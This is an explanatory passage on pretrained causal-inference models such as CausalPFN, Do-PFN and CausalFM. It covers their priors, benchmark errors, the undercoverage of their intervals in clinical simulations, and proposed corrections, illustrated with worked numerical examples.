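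Suppose a task has a single feature, x, which is 0 in half the rows and 1 in the rest.

| x | Chance of action | Average outcome without action | Average outcome with action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 1 | 80% | 20 | 26 | 6 |

The true average effect is 4. In the rows that the network sees, outcomes average 23.2 with the action and 12.0 without it, a difference of 11.2, because rows with x = 1 have higher outcomes anyway and receive the action more often. If the query is x = 1 without the action, the right answer is 20. CausalPFN divides the range of possible outcomes into 1,024 intervals and gives each a probability. The training loss is approximately

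−log q(μ_t(x) | x, t, D)

where D is the visible dataset and q is the probability the network gives to the interval containing the true value. If q is 5%, the loss is 3.0, and raising q to 10% lowers it to 2.3.

Each training task has different columns and a different rule for who receives the action, so the network has to learn how to estimate effects from a dataset rather than memorise answers. The average loss across all tasks is lowest when the network gives the same answer as Bayes' rule with the developers' task generator as the prior, so every later estimate depends on that generator.

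### Three priors

CausalPFN's generator makes the action depend only on the visible features and chance, so unconfoundedness and overlap hold in every task.

*Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader prior. It generates each task from a random structural causal model, some with hidden confounders, and simulates an action by replacing the action's equation with a constant. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, give a small example of a structural causal model, with T = X² + 1 + noise and Y = T − X + noise. When X is 2, T averages 5 and Y averages 3, but setting T to 1 changes the average of Y to −1. Do-PFN itself covers actions with two options. It has 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card.

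Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, propose CausalFM, a framework for training a model for a particular causal setting. They cover three:

- **Back-door:** unconfoundedness holds, as in CausalPFN.
- **Front-door:** a hidden confounder may affect both action and outcome, but the action works entirely through a recorded intermediate step, such as a discount that works only by bringing people into the shop.
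- **Instrumental variable:** a recorded factor changes who receives the action but affects the outcome only through it, such as a random fault that stopped some discount emails. Ma and colleagues also assume that the hidden confounder's influence simply adds to the action's.

| | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Real and artificial tables with simulated actions | Random causal models with many different graphs | Random neural networks arranged to fit one setting |
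| Assumptions | Unconfoundedness and overlap | None that guarantee the effect can be identified | Those of the chosen setting |
| Output for features x | Distribution of the average outcome under each action | Distribution of individual outcomes under each action | Distribution of the difference between the two potential outcomes |

The three models' output distributions reflect different kinds of uncertainty. CausalPFN's distribution should narrow as the dataset grows, while Do-PFN's stays wide even with unlimited data because similar people have different outcomes. The spread of CausalFM's distribution depends partly on its prior, because no dataset contains both potential outcomes for the same person.

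### When two causal models fit the same data

Suppose half the people in a dataset received an action, and 60% of them had a good outcome, compared with 40% of the others. There are no recorded features. In one causal model, the action raises the chance of a good outcome by 20 points. In another, a hidden confounder produces the whole difference and the action does nothing. Both models fit the data equally well, so Bayes' rule gives

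posterior odds = prior odds × 1

and more data will not change the odds. If 70% of the training tasks that produce such data are of the first kind, the best estimate of the effect is 0.7 × 20, or 14 points. If only 30% are, it is 6 points. When acting costs 10 points, an engine using the first prior would act and an engine using the second would not, although both have the same records.

CausalPFN's prior excludes the second causal model, so it would estimate 20 points and, with a large dataset, give a very narrow distribution around that estimate. Balazadeh and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian estimates converge to the truth for almost all processes drawn from the prior only if the prior rules out such ambiguity. Do-PFN would give a compromise between the two explanations, with a wider distribution. Robertson and colleagues report that its predictions reflected this uncertainty in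 their experiments. Ma and colleagues object that the estimate may never converge to the true effect, however much data the user collects. They want the user to decide which setting applies before estimating the effect. But the user can get this wrong, and Stith and colleagues point out that unconfoundedness can't be tested in practice.

### What the new dataset must contain

With a pretrained causal model, the shop doesn't have to choose, tune and fit an estimator after the data arrive. In the earlier example of a competitor's price cut, it would still need 130 days to gather cases and observe purchases, and would save only the wait for the next refit. Early estimates could also be less noisy if the model's prior resembles the shop's customers, but the shop can't be sure that it does before it has outcomes.

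The dataset has no rows for a new action, so these models have nothing to compare, and the shop would need a method like CaML.

Missing overlap causes a similar problem for part of the dataset. If the shop never offered loyal customers a discount, CausalPFN will still estimate an effect for them by extrapolating from other customers, using patterns from its training tasks. Two synthetic worlds could produce the same records even if discounts affect loyal customers differently in each, so the estimate again depends on the prior. Ma and colleagues suggest using the model's uncertainty to detect poor overlap, which works only if the prior includes enough worlds that fit the same records but have different effects.

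### Benchmark results

Balazadeh and colleagues compared CausalPFN with 12 established methods on 310 datasets with known effects. IHDP is based on a programme for infants, ACIC 2016 on a competition for causal estimators, and the two Lalonde datasets on a job training study. The table shows the typical error in the estimated effect for each case, in thousands for Lalonde. The X-learner estimates individual effects, then fits a model to them.

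| Method | IHDP | ACIC 2016 | Lalonde CPS | Lalonde PSID | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.58 | 0.92 | 8.96 | 14.40 | 2.3 |
| T-learner | 1.73 | 0.76 | 9.22 | 15.16 | 3.6 |
| X-learner | 3.31 | 0.60 | 12.15 | 20.28 | 7.5 |
| TabPFN, no causal training | 0.95 | 0.54 | 9.45 | 18.70 | not ranked |

CausalPFN had the best average rank across the 310 datasets, but five of the established methods beat it on ACIC 2016, which supplied only ten of them. When estimating each dataset's average effect, its average rank of 4.45 was slightly behind the T-learner's 4.31. TabPFN did surprisingly well for a model trained only to predict outcomes. Training it for another 48 hours on CausalPFN's tasks reduced its error on Lalonde PSID from 18.7 to 14.9, which suggests that the causal prior is useful.

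Five large randomised marketing trials gave six further comparisons. Each method was scored on how well it ranked customers by how much the promotion would influence them, with the best method in each comparison scoring 1. CausalPFN averaged 0.952 and the X-learner 0.944. CausalPFN's lead came from Lenta alone, where it scored 1.000 and the X-learner 0.771. Without Lenta, the X-learner leads by 0.978 to 0.942. The four largest trials each had about a million rows, and these results come from samples of 50,000. CausalPFN did worse on the full tables because PFNs have trouble with very long contexts.

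Do-PFN's main tests covered six causal structures and more than 1,000 synthetic datasets. Robertson and colleagues report that it performed about as well as methods given the true causal graph, and significantly better than standard methods that lacked the graph. Ma and colleagues describe CausalFM as competitive with methods trained separately for each dataset.

A later comparison, *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), tested all three models in the same settings. These are errors under its default conditions:

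| Method | Back-door | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| CausalFM | 0.233 | 0.551 |
| TabPFN with a doubly robust learner | 0.143 | not listed |
| Neural network using the front-door formula | not listed | 0.227 |

A doubly robust learner combines a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the action. CausalPFN was the most accurate of the three pretrained models where its assumption held, though its lead over CausalFM was small compared with the variation in the results. Its error more than doubled in the front-door setting, while Do-PFN's hardly changed. CausalFM's poor front-door result is surprising because its framework covers that setting. The comparison may have used its back-door version. In both settings, a conventional formula that matched the causal structure did better than all three models.

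### Coverage in two clinical scenarios

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a treatment for all its patients needs the average effect and a reliable interval around it. Coverage is the share of datasets in which the interval contains the true value, and should be 95% for a 95% interval. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measured coverage in simulations based on two sets of medical records. The first set covered 570 patients, and the simulations concerned how cutting a muscle near the pancreas during an endoscopic procedure affects the risk of pancreatitis. The second covered 2,260 patients, and the simulations concerned how chemotherapy affects the risk that breast cancer returns or the patient dies within five years.

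The researchers used the records to calculate how often each kind of patient received the treatment and how often each outcome followed. They used these frequencies to simulate 1,000 datasets for each sample size. All confounders were observed and overlap held, so the data met CausalPFN's assumptions.

| Patients per dataset | Coverage, pancreatitis | Interval width | Average error | Coverage, breast cancer |
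|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.3% | 14.2 points | 3.0 points | 67.1% |
| 500 | 67.4% | 9.1 points | 3.1 points | 69.7% |
| 1,000 | 54.3% | 6.5 points | 3.1 points | 67.6% |

Interval width and average error are for the pancreatitis scenario, where the true effect was about 6 points. More data made CausalPFN's interval narrower without reducing its average error, so coverage fell. With 1,000 patients, a standard logistic regression with predictions averaged over the patients' features had coverage of 94.5% in the pancreatitis scenario and 95.4% in the other. The regression took about five seconds, and CausalPFN took about ten.

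CausalPFN's intervals were too narrow as well as biased. After Mourao and colleagues shifted them to remove the average error, their coverage with 1,000 patients was still only 84% for pancreatitis and 74% for breast cancer. Inverse-probability weighting with TabPFN had close to the right coverage, but computing an interval required 599 repeated analyses, which took more than an hour and a half on a laptop processor.

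Two scenarios are too few to show how often CausalPFN fails, and the researchers reduced every feature to two categories. They conclude that neither model is practical for causal inference yet and suggest that training on real data might help.

### A prior that data do not overwrite

In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for errors that persist as datasets grow. Balazadeh also led the work on CausalPFN. They find that a PFN's prior can favour datasets with almost no confounding, even from recorded features. The PFN then corrects too little for those features, and in some cases no amount of data overcomes this. In the synthetic task above, confounding adds 7.2 to the true effect of 4, so a model that removed only half of that bias would estimate 7.6.

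This can be consistent with the proof that CausalPFN's estimates converge to the truth. The proof covers almost all processes drawn from the prior, but the prior may almost never produce data like a strongly confounded real dataset. The proof also concerns exact Bayesian estimates, which the trained network only approximates. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) adds that earlier work on causal PFNs proved at most that the estimates converge, and did not study how they behave as they converge.

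The remedy of Melnychuk and colleagues corrects the average effect by using the model's errors on observed outcomes. For a single set of predictions, the corrected estimate is

(1/n) Σ [ μ̂₁(Xᵢ) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ) + wᵢ × (Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ]

where μ̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ) is the predicted outcome under the action that case i actually received. If π(x) is the chance of receiving the action, wᵢ is 1/π(Xᵢ) for cases that received it and −1/(1 − π(Xᵢ)) for the others.

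Suppose the model predicts 17 instead of 20 for x = 1 without the action and is otherwise right. It then estimates effects of 2 and 9, which average 5.5. Cases with x = 1 and no action make up 10% of the dataset. Their outcomes are 3 higher than predicted and their weight is −5, so the correction is 0.1 × −5 × 3 = −1.5. Adding this to 5.5 gives the correct average effect of 4.

The full method applies this kind of correction to many plausible versions of the outcome and treatment models, which produces an interval as well as an estimate. Melnychuk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the result approaches that of the best conventional estimators as the dataset grows. In their experiments, the corrected PFNs were often better calibrated than other Bayesian methods on limited data. They mainly used TabPFN, because CausalPFN and CausalFM don't provide the full distribution of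 outcomes that the procedure needs. The correction also needs overlap. If every case with x = 1 received the action, there would be no untreated cases with x = 1 from which to measure the model's errors.

### Errors shared across cases

Intervals for average effects can also fail because of how software combines predictions for individual cases. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-Level Aggregation Breaks Coverage in Causal Foundation Models*, found that CausalPFN treats its errors on different cases as independent. In fact they tend to go in the same direction, because all the cases come from the same causal process and the model is unsure what that process is. If each case's error has variance σ² and the correlation between errors is ρ, the variance of the error in the average over k cases is

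(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

CausalPFN leaves out the part in brackets. Suppose each error is typically 10 points and the correlation is only 0.02.

| Cases averaged | Typical error if independent | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |

On ACIC 2016, where each dataset has 4,802 cases, CausalPFN's 95% interval for the average effect contained the true value in only eight of 40 datasets (20%). The estimated correlation was 0.02. CausalPFN's intervals for single cases were wider than necessary, which compensated for the mistake in small groups. The formula predicts that coverage falls below 95% in groups of more than 32 cases and reaches 20% for the full dataset. Observed coverage fell below 95% beyond 30 cases and matched the predicted 20% for the full dataset.

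The same model may therefore produce adequate intervals for an engine that decides case by case, but badly overconfident ones for a policy applied to everyone.

Schulman and colleagues address this by predicting the group's effect jointly. One version draws a single plausible description of the causal process, calculates the whole group's average effect under it, and repeats this many times. The other predicts the distribution of the group's average effect directly. They added each as a small extra network to an unchanged CausalPFN and tested them on 240 datasets from six benchmarks. The two versions' intervals contained the true average effect in 90% and 89% of the datasets, compared with 53% for CausalPFN's own intervals. Both still fall short of 95%, and neither removes bias that comes from the prior.

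### Outside the training prior

Balazadeh and colleagues tested CausalPFN on datasets that don't resemble its training tasks. They trained versions of the model on effects that follow either waves or polynomials, then tested each version on both kinds. Intervals for individual effects were reliable or too wide on the kind a version was trained on, and far too narrow on the other kind.

Their remedy is to rescale the model's confidence for each dataset. Because the true effects are unknown, they adjust a single setting, called the temperature, until the model's intervals contain the right share of observed outcomes. Outcomes include random variation that the intervals weren't meant to cover, so this tends to make the intervals for effects too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow. The adjustment removed the overconfidence in these tests, but it doesn't account for errors that cases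 share. On ACIC 2016, Schulman and colleagues found that the interval for the average effect contained the true value in 18 of 40 datasets without the adjustment and in eight with it.

A treatment policy can also be new to a model. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents PICLE-PFN, which predicts the outcome of a rule that a doctor applies over several visits, such as giving a drug whenever blood pressure exceeds some level. The model receives past patients' histories together with the treatment the rule would have prescribed at each visit, so the user doesn't have to describe the rule in words or equations. PICLE-PFN had the lowest error in six of seven synthetic or partly synthetic settings, up to 12.2% lower than the strongest competitor's. It was also 100 to 5,000 times faster to apply than a comparably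 accurate method.

Its training tasks include fixed sequences of treatments and rules that respond to the patient's condition. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such examples contain all the information about the rule needed to determine its effect, provided that unconfoundedness and overlap hold at every visit. The proof doesn't guarantee accuracy for a rule unlike those in training. If a rule stops the drug only after a laboratory result that occurs in three of 1,000 histories, the model has just three examples from which to learn that part of the rule. And unless doctors sometimes stopped the drug in that situation, the records contain no evidence of what happens next.

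### Choosing a method from the data

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, adapt a general tabular model such as TabPFN to each dataset instead of relying on a fixed causal prior. Their method, MoE-Learner, represents every case in four ways, which they call experts:

- by how features and action together relate to the outcome
- by how the features relate to who received the action
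- by how the features alone relate to the outcome
- by the features themselves, on a common scale

For each representation, the method finds the treated and untreated cases most similar to the one in question and estimates the effect as the difference between their weighted average outcomes. It chooses among the four representations using a variogram, a tool from geology that measures how much values differ as the distance between them grows. If nearby cases have outcomes of 10, 11 and 12 in one representation and 4, 10 and 25 in another, the method chooses the first over the second.

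MoE-Learner had the best average rank on IHDP, ACIC and Lalonde, and it chose different experts for different datasets. However, the variogram measures how well a representation organizes observed outcomes, and a representation can do this well without separating the action's effect from confounding. The two causal models in the earlier example produce identical records, so they also produce identical variograms. Ma and Wolfinger accept that their method still needs the standard causal assumptions. They also cite work that lets the user give a pretrained model partial knowledge of the causal graph, which can rule out some explanations that the data can't.

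### Distribution shift between context and query

CausalPFN and Do-PFN are pretrained only on tasks where the query comes from the same synthetic process as the context, so neither is trained to use records from one environment to estimate effects in another. For example, if a shop's records all predate a competitor's price cut, CausalPFN will estimate the effect the shop's discount had before that cut.

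None of the results above combthe a real distribution shift with effects measured by an experiment. The clinical scenarios and the benchmarks with known effects involve simulation, and Balazadeh and colleagues' change from waves to polynomials was artificial. The marketing trials were real experiments, but the context and test customers came from the same campaign.

A pretrained model could be tested on Allcott's exercise of predicting the effect at each of Opower's first ten sites from the other nine, with those nine as context. To be useful, it would have to beat the average error of 0.33 percentage points that Allcott got with no adjustment.
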